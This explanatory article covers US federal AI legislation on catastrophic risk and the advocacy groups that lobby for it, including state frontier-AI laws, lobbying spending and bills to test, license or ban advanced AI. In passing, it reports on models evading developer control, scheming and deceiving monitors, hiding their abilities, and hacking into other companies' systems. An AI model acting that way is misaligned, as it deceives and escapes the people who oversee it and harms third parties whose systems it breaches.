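# Catastrophic-risk advocacy and US federal AI legislation

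## How a federal AI bill is made and what counts as catastrophic risk

Catastrophic-risk advocates are organisations outside the AI companies whose main aim in the US Congress is a law against catastrophic or existential risk from AI. They worry about events such as a biological attack prepared with a model's help, or a developer losing control of its model. They have pressed Congress since 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. By early December 2026 Congress had passed no such law, although three states had.

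By September 2026, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Only a few deal with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. These include two House texts, the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act. Senators spent September negotiating a third, a draft that would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Neither chamber appears to have held a floor vote on any of the three. On 7 December, Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, still treated a federal standard as a possible result of the Democrats' gains in the November midterms.

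### From discussion draft to law

Sponsors of a large bill often begin with a discussion draft, text that they publish for comment before they formally introduce the bill. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a U.S. House of Representatives discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The draft leaves the bill number and statement of purpose blank. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), counted 269 pages and noted that the House Democratic Commission on AI came out against the text within hours. Drawing out such objections is roughly the purpose of a discussion draft, since the sponsors can still easily change the wording and nobody has had to vote.

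When a member introduces a bill, it gets a number and goes to a committee. In the House, much technology legislation goes to Energy and Commerce, where both Obernolte and Trahan sit. The committee may hold hearings and then a markup, the session at which members amend the bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. Most bills never get a markup, because the chair sets the agenda and can leave a bill off it. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that in late August 2026 Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia was still asking for a September markup of the FRONTIER Act.

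A simple majority passes a bill on the House floor, and the majority party's leaders largely decide which bills get there. The House also has a faster procedure, suspension of the rules, which suits bills that almost nobody opposes. It allows forty minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires the support of two-thirds of those voting. On 8 December 2026, the House used it to pass a bill on public safety officers' benefits by 392 votes to 8, according to *Officer John Barnes and Chief Michael Ansbro Public Safety Officers’ Benefit Program* (2026) on the vote-tracking site Yeas & Nays.

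Passing a bill is harder in the Senate, where senators can prolong debate on most bills until sixty of the hundred vote to end it. In practice, a contested bill therefore needs sixty votes, not fifty-one. Neither party has held sixty seats in more than a decade, so a law on frontier AI needs support from both, and a determined minority can ask for something in return for its votes.

Both chambers must pass identical text. The president can then sign the bill or veto it, and two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto. If the president does nothing for ten days, not counting Sundays, the bill becomes law unless Congress has adjourned and left the president no way to return it.

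Senators can skip most of this by unanimous consent. A senator asks the chamber to pass a bill immediately, and it passes without a recorded vote unless any senator objects. This is the quickest way through the Senate for a bill with a sympathetic victim and few organised opponents, but a bill that puts new duties on some of the country's most valuable companies will probably draw at least one objection.

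Lawmakers can also attach a measure to a bill that Congress feels it must pass, above all the annual defence authorisation act, which it has passed every year for more than six decades. These acts include many provisions that have little to do with defence. The text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* that the U.S. House of Representatives published in December 2026 includes a water resources act and a forestry act. *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (Ripon Advance, 2025) reports that the previous year's bill had language on survivor benefits for the families of firefighters who die of job-related cancers. An AI provision that gets into such a bill needs no floor vote of its own. But a small number of committee and party leaders settle the final text, largely in private, and they tend to drop whatever might endanger the rest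 of the bill. Opponents of state AI laws can also try to attach their measures to these bills.

Any bill that has not cleared both chambers when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text the next day, but the bill gets a new number and starts again in committee, under new chairs if the majority has changed. The deadline matters less for a discussion draft, which was never formally pending. Congress can still pass bills during the lame-duck session, the weeks between a November election and the new Congress in January, when members who have lost or are retiring still vote. On 1 December 2026, for example, the House passed a permitting bill that the Senate had amended, as the House Committee on Energy and Commerce announced in *House Passes Permitting Reforms to Lower Costs and Unleash American Energy* (2026).

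### What the drafts count as catastrophic

The June draft defines catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk of the death of, or serious injury to," upwards of fifty people, or of more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property, "as a result of a frontier model" doing one of the following:

- giving help "that is not publicly available" to someone developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
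- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, "with no meaningful human oversight or intervention";
- "evading control" of its developer or user.

The definition sets which risks a developer has to look for, write down and reduce. It excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. A risk can meet the definition before any harm has happened.

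The thresholds are low compared with what the advocates fear most. A regional airliner crash can injure more than fifty people, and the definition does not distinguish an event of that size from human extinction. Loss of control, the danger most specific to AI, is one item on the list and must meet the same thresholds as the others.

The draft also limits which models count. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning, and a "large frontier developer" is a company with such a model and more than $500 million in annual revenue. Computing power is only a proxy for what a model can do, so such a threshold misses a dangerous model trained with less. In the findings that open SB 53, California's legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may come to pose significant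 catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need more legislation (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

The federal draft's wording comes largely from state laws, but changes that look small may be significant. The Future of Privacy Forum points out in *Frontier AI Goes Federal* that the state laws count only deaths, injuries or losses "arising from a single incident", and that the draft omits this condition. An unsupervised model might, for example, run thousands of small frauds over several months. Theft by false pretences is on the list, and the total losses might well pass $1 billion. A lawyer could argue under the state laws that no single incident came near the threshold, but that argument is much weaker under the draft.

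Most of what people complain about in AI today falls outside the definition, including sexual deepfakes, chatbots that harm children, ordinary fraud, discrimination and job loss. These harms may affect far more than fifty people in total, but a biased hiring tool, for example, does not count at any scale because it is not a weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from control. The June draft addresses some of these matters in separate sections on financial crime, the impersonation of federal officials and notice of layoffs. State legislatures have mostly started with present harms. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts New York's statute with the majority of state AI laws and proposals, which deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception. The European Union separates present harms from catastrophic risk less sharply. Its rules for the most capable models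 also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, as the Washington think tank CSIS notes in *Toward a Federal Framework*.

### CAISI

The federal government already has a body that tests frontier models, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it. According to CSIS, CAISI has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before public release, with national security in mind.

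The companies entered these agreements voluntarily, and no statute establishes CAISI, so a commerce secretary could shrink or close it without asking Congress. The June draft would give it a statutory basis by requiring the secretary to establish it within sixty days of enactment. Many of the duties the draft lists, such as evaluations, guidelines and voluntary standards, would give CAISI little power over companies. Other sections would give it more, since it would receive companies' incident reports and license their outside auditors. Much of the argument over federal bills is about how far to move CAISI from a testing partner towards a regulator.

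### The three state laws

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. The act took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first law of its kind in the country. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework, a document on how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of models used only within the company. With each new frontier model, the developer must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and the extent to which it used outside evaluators, which the act does not require. Developers must report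 a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within fifteen days, or alert a suitable authority within twenty-four hours if lives are in imminent danger. Theft of weights and loss of control count as incidents only if they lead to death or injury, but a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt. The act also protects whistleblowers, and the Future of Privacy Forum gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation.

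New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed an amendment she had negotiated with lawmakers on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the first version with a text that follows California's law, often word for word. The threshold in the amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Legislature) is "more than fifty" people, though some summaries still give it as 100. The amended law is stricter than California's on timing, giving developers seventy-two hours to report an incident. It also creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services to administer the law and write rules. Large developers must file an ownership statement with that office, renew it every two years and pay a share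 of the office's costs. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Lawmakers dropped an early requirement for outside evaluation of models after what CSIS calls fierce opposition.

Illinois restored a form of the audit requirement when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify the annual independent audit as the act's main step beyond the other two states. The act takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin in January 2028. Developers must report incidents within seventy-two hours, and penalties match New York's. The text engrossed by the Illinois General Assembly (*Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) bars an auditor from having a financial interest in the developer and forbids the developer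 to make payment depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act and whether its internal controls work. The audit is limited because the company writes its own framework, so much of the auditor's work is checking the company against its own promises.

None of the three laws lets an official stop a release because a model looks dangerous. They mostly require what the largest developers were already doing voluntarily, a fact recorded in the findings of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. CSIS concludes that stricter state proposals failed while those close to industry practice became law.

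### Floors and ceilings

Preemption occurs when a federal law displaces state law on the same matter. Suppose, for example, that a developer loses control of a model in New York, someone is injured, and the danger then passes. New York law gives the company seventy-two hours to report the incident, while the June draft, like California's law, would give it fifteen days.

If Congress enacted the fifteen days as a floor, New York could keep its shorter deadline, and the company would have to report to the state within three days and to the federal government within fifteen. If Congress enacted it as a ceiling, fifteen days would replace New York's deadline and apply everywhere. Either version would add protection in a state like Texas, which is not among the three states, but a ceiling would reduce protection in New York. The draft leans towards a ceiling, since for three years it would bar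 state laws "specifically regulating the development of" an AI model. It is debatable how much of the three state laws that phrase covers.

The three states' own laws take a milder approach. Each provides for a state agency to accept compliance with a federal reporting standard in place of the state's if the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. Illinois also requires equivalent audits, and New York requires copies of the reports. A fifteen-day federal rule would probably satisfy California, though the draft defines an incident somewhat differently. The rule seems very unlikely to satisfy New York or Illinois.

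## The groups that lobby Congress on catastrophic risk

Some catastrophic-risk advocates could probably accept a law like the June draft, provided it left state laws alone. Others think such a law fails to address the danger. They want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost everything. They doubt that published frameworks or annual audits would help much if somebody built it. The two camps share some funders and experts.

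### Groups that negotiate bill text

Nearly all the groups are nonprofits, and their tax status affects how much they can lobby. Donors to a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code can deduct their gifts, but the charity may spend only a limited share of its money on lobbying. A 501(c)(4) "social welfare" group may lobby as much as it likes for its cause and need not publish its donors' names, but its donors get no deduction. Several organisations run both kinds of group.

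Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a 501(c)(4) founded in 2023, probably has the largest lobbying operation of these groups. Its president, Brad Carson, is a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma. ARI wants a federal safety law for frontier developers and a statutory basis for CAISI. In October 2024, ARI and ITI, a trade association for technology companies, led more than sixty companies, universities and nonprofits in asking Congress to write CAISI's predecessor into law, according to the Longterm Wiki entry *Americans for Responsible Innovation* (2026). Congress did not. ARI also helped organise a letter in which 260 state lawmakers, almost evenly split between the parties, opposed a federal ban on state AI regulation, according to the same entry. Many technology companies wanted the ban, so some of ARI's allies in the CAISI campaign opposed it on this issue.

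The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco charity, drew wide attention in May 2023 with a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its 501(c)(4) affiliate, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, registered to lobby Congress that September. The affiliate asks for safety duties on developers, money for CAISI and tighter controls on advanced chips. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was an early and large funder of the charity. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give away much of their fortune through this grant-maker.

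Sneha Revanur started Encode in 2020 as a high-school student worried about biased algorithms, and the group took up catastrophic risk later. With the Action Fund, it co-sponsored SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed. *Encode AI Corporation*, a page on Congress.wiki, which compiles lobbying filings, lists Encode as a 501(c)(4). The group still works on both kinds of harm, so it only just fits the definition of a catastrophic-risk advocate. Encode AI (2025) reported that in the spring of 2025 its two lobbyists worked on the TAKE IT DOWN Act against sexual deepfakes, on preemption of state AI laws in that year's budget bill, and on defence purchasing rules meant to reduce the risk of weapons of mass destruction.

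The Alliance for Secure AI, which the Republican strategist Brendan Steinhauser launched in 2025, tries harder than most to reach conservatives. In *Congress needs an AI framework now*, its senior policy manager, Knapp (2026), urges members not to let a dispute over preemption block an oversight law that both parties might support. Knapp doubts that the states will produce a patchwork of conflicting rules, since California, New York and Illinois have in effect begun to set a national standard. The Alliance for Secure AI Action's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which covers late 2025, lists the annual defence bill and bills on chip exports, children's chatbots and job losses, but not the AI Risk Evaluation Act, the testing bill that Knapp calls promising. Lobbyists probably spend much of their time on bills that are advancing, and few bills on catastrophic risk were advancing then.

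Two institutes mostly supply expertise. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) analyses legal questions, such as how far a preemption clause would reach. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, studies how outsiders could audit a frontier developer. An audit clause has to specify what the auditor may see and who may hire the auditor, and few congressional offices have staff who know the field well enough to make those choices.

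### Groups that want a pause or a ban

ControlAI is a nonprofit that Andrea Miotti founded in Britain in 2023. It has lobbied in Washington since mid-2025 under its US director, Connor Leahy, and wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. ControlAI does not support policies that fail to address the extinction risk, and gives a moratorium on data centres as an example.

PauseAI has similar aims but campaigns more publicly. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, started it in 2023, and its volunteers protest outside AI companies and visit legislators. They want a treaty that would pause the training of the most powerful models until developers can show they are safe. PauseAI US is a separate charity.

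Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a charity, in 2000 and later turned it to the technical problem of controlling a superhuman AI. MIRI's leaders came to believe that nobody would solve this problem in time, and they now argue for an international halt to frontier development. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made this case to a general audience in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Several of MIRI's largest gifts came from people who had made money in cryptocurrency.

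The Future of Life Institute (FLI) only partly belongs with these groups. The physicist Max Tegmark and others founded it as a charity in 2014, and most of its money came from a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency worth about $665 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of Ethereum. In March 2023, FLI published an open letter that asked companies to pause their largest training runs for six months. In October 2025, it published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. But FLI also lobbies on AI policy more generally, and has hired the law firm Dentons to do so, according to Congress.wiki's *Future of Life Institute*.

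### What the groups spend on lobbying

Organisations that lobby Congress file quarterly reports on their lobbying spending and the bills they lobbied on. The figures below come from one of Encode's reports and from two reference sites, Congress.wiki and Longterm Wiki. They cover different periods, and Longterm Wiki gives no period for ARI, so the table is unreliable for ranking the groups by spending. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* (2026) splits the group's total into $310,000 for its own staff and $110,000 for an outside firm, but the site's automated check could not confirm the sum.

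| Group | Reported lobbying | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | $2.1 million | not stated | Longterm Wiki |
| Future of Life Institute | about $450,000 | all filings to March 2026 | Congress.wiki |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | about $420,000 | 2025 | Longterm Wiki |
| Encode | $50,000 | April to June 2025 | Encode AI |

Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta alone spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. That is nearly three times the figure for ARI in the table.

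Filers round their lobbying spending to the nearest $10,000, and an organisation with its own lobbyists need not report a quarter in which it spends less than $13,000, according to ProPublica's lobbying database. The reports also mostly exclude advertising, policy research and the salaries of congressional fellows. A group that works mainly through volunteers or grants can therefore have more influence than its filings suggest.

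### How they work on an office

A group typically starts by requesting a private briefing with a member of Congress. It often meets with an aide instead, who may cover health and trade as well as technology. The group explains the risk, asks what the member thinks and tries to establish a reason to meet again.

Lawmakers also arrange briefings for one another, and in private ones senators can ask basic questions off camera. Sanders organised a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September 2026. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026) named the three speakers due to address it for an hour as Tegmark, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had worked for years at Open Philanthropy.

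If an office is interested, the group can offer draft text. An aide may start from that draft, which the chamber's lawyers then put into legal form. After the sponsors release the bill, groups suggest changes, such as a shorter reporting deadline or a wider definition of an incident. Working on the text is probably the most valuable thing the negotiating groups do, but it is hard to see from outside because a published bill does not list who suggested its clauses.

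Testimony is more visible, but committee leaders choose the witnesses, so a group needs an ally before it can testify. In July 2023 the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell warned a Senate subcommittee about losing control of advanced AI. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led that subcommittee, introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act two years later. The hearing may have influenced them, although both were already interested enough to hold it.

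Groups with money can hire lobbyists who already know people in congressional offices. A *Lobbying Report* (2026) that Jeffrey Starr signed in July covers lobbying on "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence", and for alignment research funding and a permanent, funded CAISI. The seven lobbyists it lists include two former Republican congressmen, Chris Stewart and Anderson Ferguson, and a former digital director for Nancy Pelosi. Together, the seven have worked for members of both parties in both chambers, so they can usually find someone willing to talk to them.

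Some groups also press Congress through constituents. ControlAI says it has helped people send elected officials more than 195,000 messages supporting a ban. If all of them went to Congress, each member would have received about 360. An office would notice that many on an unfamiliar subject, but aides tend to give form messages less weight than a personal letter or a visit, so some groups train volunteers to meet staff in person. Democracy in Practice's *Cheat Sheet* gives volunteers figures to mention, such as a poll in which 97% of Americans agreed that AI needs rules, and replies for an aide who thinks the subject sounds like science fiction. It advises them to build a relationship rather than treat the meeting as a sales pitch.

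Advertising can bring in more callers. A group may buy television time in a member's district, sponsor online videos that link to a contact form, or put up posters where congressional staff will see them. Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* that safety-aligned donors also paid for campaigning in the 2026 midterms.

### One campaign, from first meeting to public act

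ControlAI has published unusually detailed figures on its work. Its longest record is in Britain, where it started with no supporters in Parliament. Its staff asked lawmakers for meetings, told them bluntly that superintelligence could cause human extinction, and invited them to support its campaign publicly. ControlAI says each lawmaker who agreed made the next meeting slightly easier to get, because colleagues heard about the issue from someone they knew. When its staff began lobbying in Canada, Germany and the United States, they could open meetings by citing dozens of British supporters.

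In little more than a year, ControlAI briefed over 200 parliamentarians and assembled a coalition of more than 110 UK lawmakers who recognise superintelligence as a national security threat, according to Andrea Miotti (2026) in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*. The campaign led to two debates in the House of Lords. In March 2026 it produced a cross-party amendment to a government bill in the Commons, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum. The assessment compares ControlAI's recruitment of lawmakers with that of eight other British campaigns, including Friends of the Earth's Big Ask and Greenpeace's Climate Vote, taking account of staff numbers and the advantages each had at launch. It rates further funding for the outreach as likely to be among the most cost-effective options for donors who take extinction risk seriously.

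That may be right about recruitment. But a backbencher risks little by signing a statement, and proposing an amendment doesn't mean it will pass.

ControlAI's results in the United States are weaker. Miotti reported that the group had briefed more than 90 congressional offices by March 2026, and ControlAI now gives a combined count of over 100 members of Congress and staff. On 3 September, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that Sanders had taken up the idea of a ban, which is ControlAI's central demand. FLI, MIRI and several famous scientists had been pressing the same idea for at least a year, so this is weak evidence that ControlAI's briefings influenced him.

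### The Pro-Human AI Assembly

FLI has worked to show Congress that people in both parties fear AI. On 4 March 2026 a coalition that included Steve Bannon, progressives, labour unions and religious groups announced a joint declaration. AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) described it as 34 principles under five themes, including keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentrated power and holding companies accountable. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote curbs* (2026) put the number at 33 and attributed the principles to FLI.

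On 15 September FLI held an all-day Pro-Human AI Assembly in Washington. Sanders, a socialist, and Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, spoke there. Curi's *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (2026) had announced a third speaker, the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon. Sanders and Bannon called for stronger oversight and a slowdown, and Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day (Stan, *Hit the brakes*, 2026). Curi described the event as a sign that AI is upsetting the usual alliances and putting new pressure on Washington (*AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, 2026).

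Sanders and Bannon both oppose the big technology companies. Sanders objects to leaving humanity's future to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs", and Bannon's populist followers distrust the same companies. Because Sanders has only one vote in the Senate and Bannon is not a member of Congress, their alliance helps the advocates mainly if it makes other members feel safer about supporting a bill. Republicans have a reason for caution, since Trump wants AI development to speed up, according to CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon talk* (2026).

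The allies do not agree on a bill either. In March Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting data centre construction until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* predicted that a broad coalition of AI sceptics would be hard to assemble, and ControlAI declines to support measures such as a data centre moratorium. Trahan also spoke at the assembly and said her bill with Obernolte should "just be the start", but its preemption clause has put off some safety advocates, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

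The mix of left and right can also be awkward in person. Spitfire News described a meeting of Humans First, an activist group, at which three organisers with left-wing backgrounds spoke to a mostly liberal audience. Another organiser, Joe Allen, a Trump voter and former correspondent for Bannon's *War Room*, sat in a back corner and did not speak.

### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which opened in 2023, asked Congress for more than most of the groups that negotiate legislative text. In 2024 it published a model bill under which a new federal agency would license the most advanced AI systems, and its staff presented the idea to congressional offices.

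In May 2025 its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote in *Please Donate to CAIP*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the usual donors had declined to keep funding the organisation and that it would have to close within thirty days without new money. CAIP did not get the money and shut down that year.

Green-Lowe argued that donors who worry about AI paid for too much research and too little advocacy. Another possible cause is the licensing proposal itself, which had little chance in a Congress and administration hostile to new regulation. Donors may have preferred groups with easier requests. They seem to have explained little in public, so it is hard to choose between the two accounts. The organisation already had a finished bill and contacts across Congress, but a handful of funders could still end it.

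### The dispute over donors and fellows

The best-known criticism of the advocates also concerns that dependence. In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon's Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money passed through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had helped to start in 2022. A congressional fellow works in a member's office, often for about a year, while an outside organisation pays the salary. The member gets a free specialist, who may write briefing notes, prepare the member's questions for witnesses and help to draft bills.

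The critics of the arrangement in Bordelon's report included researchers on present harms. They feared that the fellows would pull Congress towards speculative dangers and away from discrimination or fraud, where rules would constrain companies immediately. Some also saw a commercial interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and had personal ties to Anthropic's leaders, and a licensing system might benefit those companies by keeping out smaller rivals. Axios, in its report on Sanders, mentioned a related suspicion that talk of an AI apocalypse works as advertising for the industry.

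Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and that its fellows work for the offices that host them. Open Philanthropy said it did not choose or place the fellows. Supporters of the programme add that Congress lacks technical staff and has long used outside fellowships to help fill the gap. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has run a fellowship programme since the 1970s, and Bordelon himself reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and other companies had helped pay for a group of AI fellows in that programme.

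These replies address the charge that donors give fellows orders, for which Politico showed little evidence. They are weaker against the charge that donors influence who becomes a fellow. A funder concerned about catastrophic risk will tend to support programmes that attract people who share the concern, and a fellow can influence what an office reads and whom it meets without any instruction. The same is true of company funding. Congress could rely less on both kinds of funding by paying for its own experts.

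The donors have since become more openly political. Open Philanthropy Action Fund filed two lobbying reports for the second quarter of 2026, each for $110,000 paid to the same firm, according to Legis1, a site that reports on lobbying filings. Neither report lists a subject, so the money may have nothing to do with AI. Brad Carson of ARI and former congressman Chris Stewart lead Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that gives to super PACs. Super PACs must name their donors, but when a donor is a 501(c)(4), the public may never learn who supplied the money.

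Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* acknowledges that industry-friendly groups such as Build American AI also conceal their donors. But when the article was written, Public First Action was the only AI-related 501(c)(4) Transformer had found passing money to super PACs.

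## Federal bills to test, license or stop advanced AI

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable AI models and revoke the licences of companies that broke its safety rules. The subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, took up the idea and by September had a one-page framework for a licensing law.

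In between, they held the July hearing at which Bengio, Russell and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified. Amodei warned that within two or three years AI might let many more people carry out a large biological attack. Russell wanted a compulsory off-switch for systems that break into other computers or copy themselves. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all acknowledged that their models had hacked into other companies' systems, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. That year, members of both parties proposed laws requiring the kind of off-switch Russell wanted.

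Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, chose to move more slowly. Between September and December 2023, he and three colleagues held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" for senators. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Altman attended the first, which Hawley compared to a cocktail party for big technology companies. The eighth was about "doomsday scenarios". Its guests included Russell, MIRI's chief executive Malo Bourgon, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, and the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who considers such scenarios far-fetched.

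The four senators published their conclusions in May 2024 as a "roadmap". They recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on non-defence AI research. On catastrophic risk, they asked committees to work out when Congress should require tests before a model's release. They also asked for a better definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, and a better estimate of its dangers. The testimony therefore had some influence on a document from the Senate's leadership, but the roadmap had no bill text or deadline and proposed no specific duty for frontier developers. A coalition of groups concerned with present harms also objected, and accused the senators of deferring to industry in a "shadow report". Six months later the Democrats lost their majority, and Schumer lost control of the Senate's agenda.

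That left individual members to write their own proposals. The table lists the main ones by how much power they would give the government, from least to most.

| Proposal | Lead sponsors | What the government could do | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (2025) | Grassley | Make a company reinstate or compensate a worker | Not enacted |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Hawley, Blumenthal | Test a model, but not block one that does badly | In Senate committee |
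| AI Emergency Button Act (2026) | Kennedy | Require a switch that the company controls | Blocked in September |
| AI Kill Switch Act (2026) | Lieu, Nathaniel Moran | Order a shutdown after an incident | In House committee |
| Licensing framework (2023) | Blumenthal, Hawley | Refuse a licence | Never a full bill |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (2024) | Romney, Reed | Review the most dangerous models before release | Lapsed in January 2025 |
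| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) | Sanders, Casar | Pause frontier development and ban superintelligence | No floor vote |

### Protection for whistleblowers

A developer's own staff will usually notice a danger before anyone in government does, but they may have good reasons to keep quiet. Until May 2024, for example, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it.

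Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act a year later with support from both parties, and Obernolte and Lieu sponsored a House version. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report a crime or a breach of a rule, so they offer little protection to workers who warn of catastrophic risk when no rule on it exists. Grassley's bill would also protect workers who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Workers who faced retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and later go to court, and could win reinstatement and twice their lost pay. The bill would bar companies from making staff sign these rights away.

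Catastrophic-risk advocates want this kind of protection. Encode, for example, co-sponsored California's SB 53, which includes a state version. Opponents can object that "danger" is vague, and that an employee who simply dislikes a decision to release a model could use the word to justify handing over trade secrets. The bill limits that problem by protecting reports to managers and the authorities, but not leaks to the press. The bill gives the government less power than any other proposal in the table and has sponsors from both parties in both chambers, but it had not become law by December 2026.

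### Compulsory testing by the Energy Department

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. The bill would put the testing programme in the Energy Department, whose laboratories design nuclear weapons and have experience with classified work.

The bill covers any system trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same figure as in the June draft, but has no revenue threshold to limit the duties to large companies. A developer is anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" such a system for commerce, so a start-up that heavily reworked somebody else's open model would apparently count. The duties begin when a company takes steps to start a training run. The energy secretary may propose a new definition, but it takes effect only if Congress enacts a resolution approving it. This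 is odd, because the bill also directs the secretary to plan for more efficient algorithms, which let developers build stronger models with less computing power.

A developer must join the programme and, on request, hand over anything the programme needs, which may include the model's code, training data and weights, and details of how the company trained it. The three state laws mostly require documents about a model, whereas this bill could give the government the model itself. The weights could then be stolen from the government as well as from the developer, and the bill has no provision on how the department should protect them.

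The department would then estimate how likely the model is to be involved in an "adverse AI incident". The incidents are:

- loss of control;
- scheming, which means that a model deceives the people who design or run it;
- a risk that a hostile state or terrorist group will use the model as a weapon;
- a threat to critical infrastructure;
- "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets".

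The item on civil liberties and labour markets brings some present harms into the bill, though it is hard to see how anyone would test a single model's effect on employment. Loss of control is defined very broadly and includes a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which chatbots do every day. The testers would have to attack a model's safeguards at least as hard as they expect real attackers to. The programme would also arrange outside assessments where feasible.

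A developer that does not join the programme or withholds materials may not release its model and must pay at least $1 million for each day of violation. The bill sets no maximum penalty, while California caps its penalty at $1 million per violation.

Under the bill, a developer could release a model even after a bad test result. If the testers found that a model hides its abilities and could help a terrorist group make a pathogen, they would send the developer a formal report, and the department could recommend ways to contain the model. But the bill bars deployment only by companies that fail to take part, and it doesn't make a cooperative company wait for the tests to finish.

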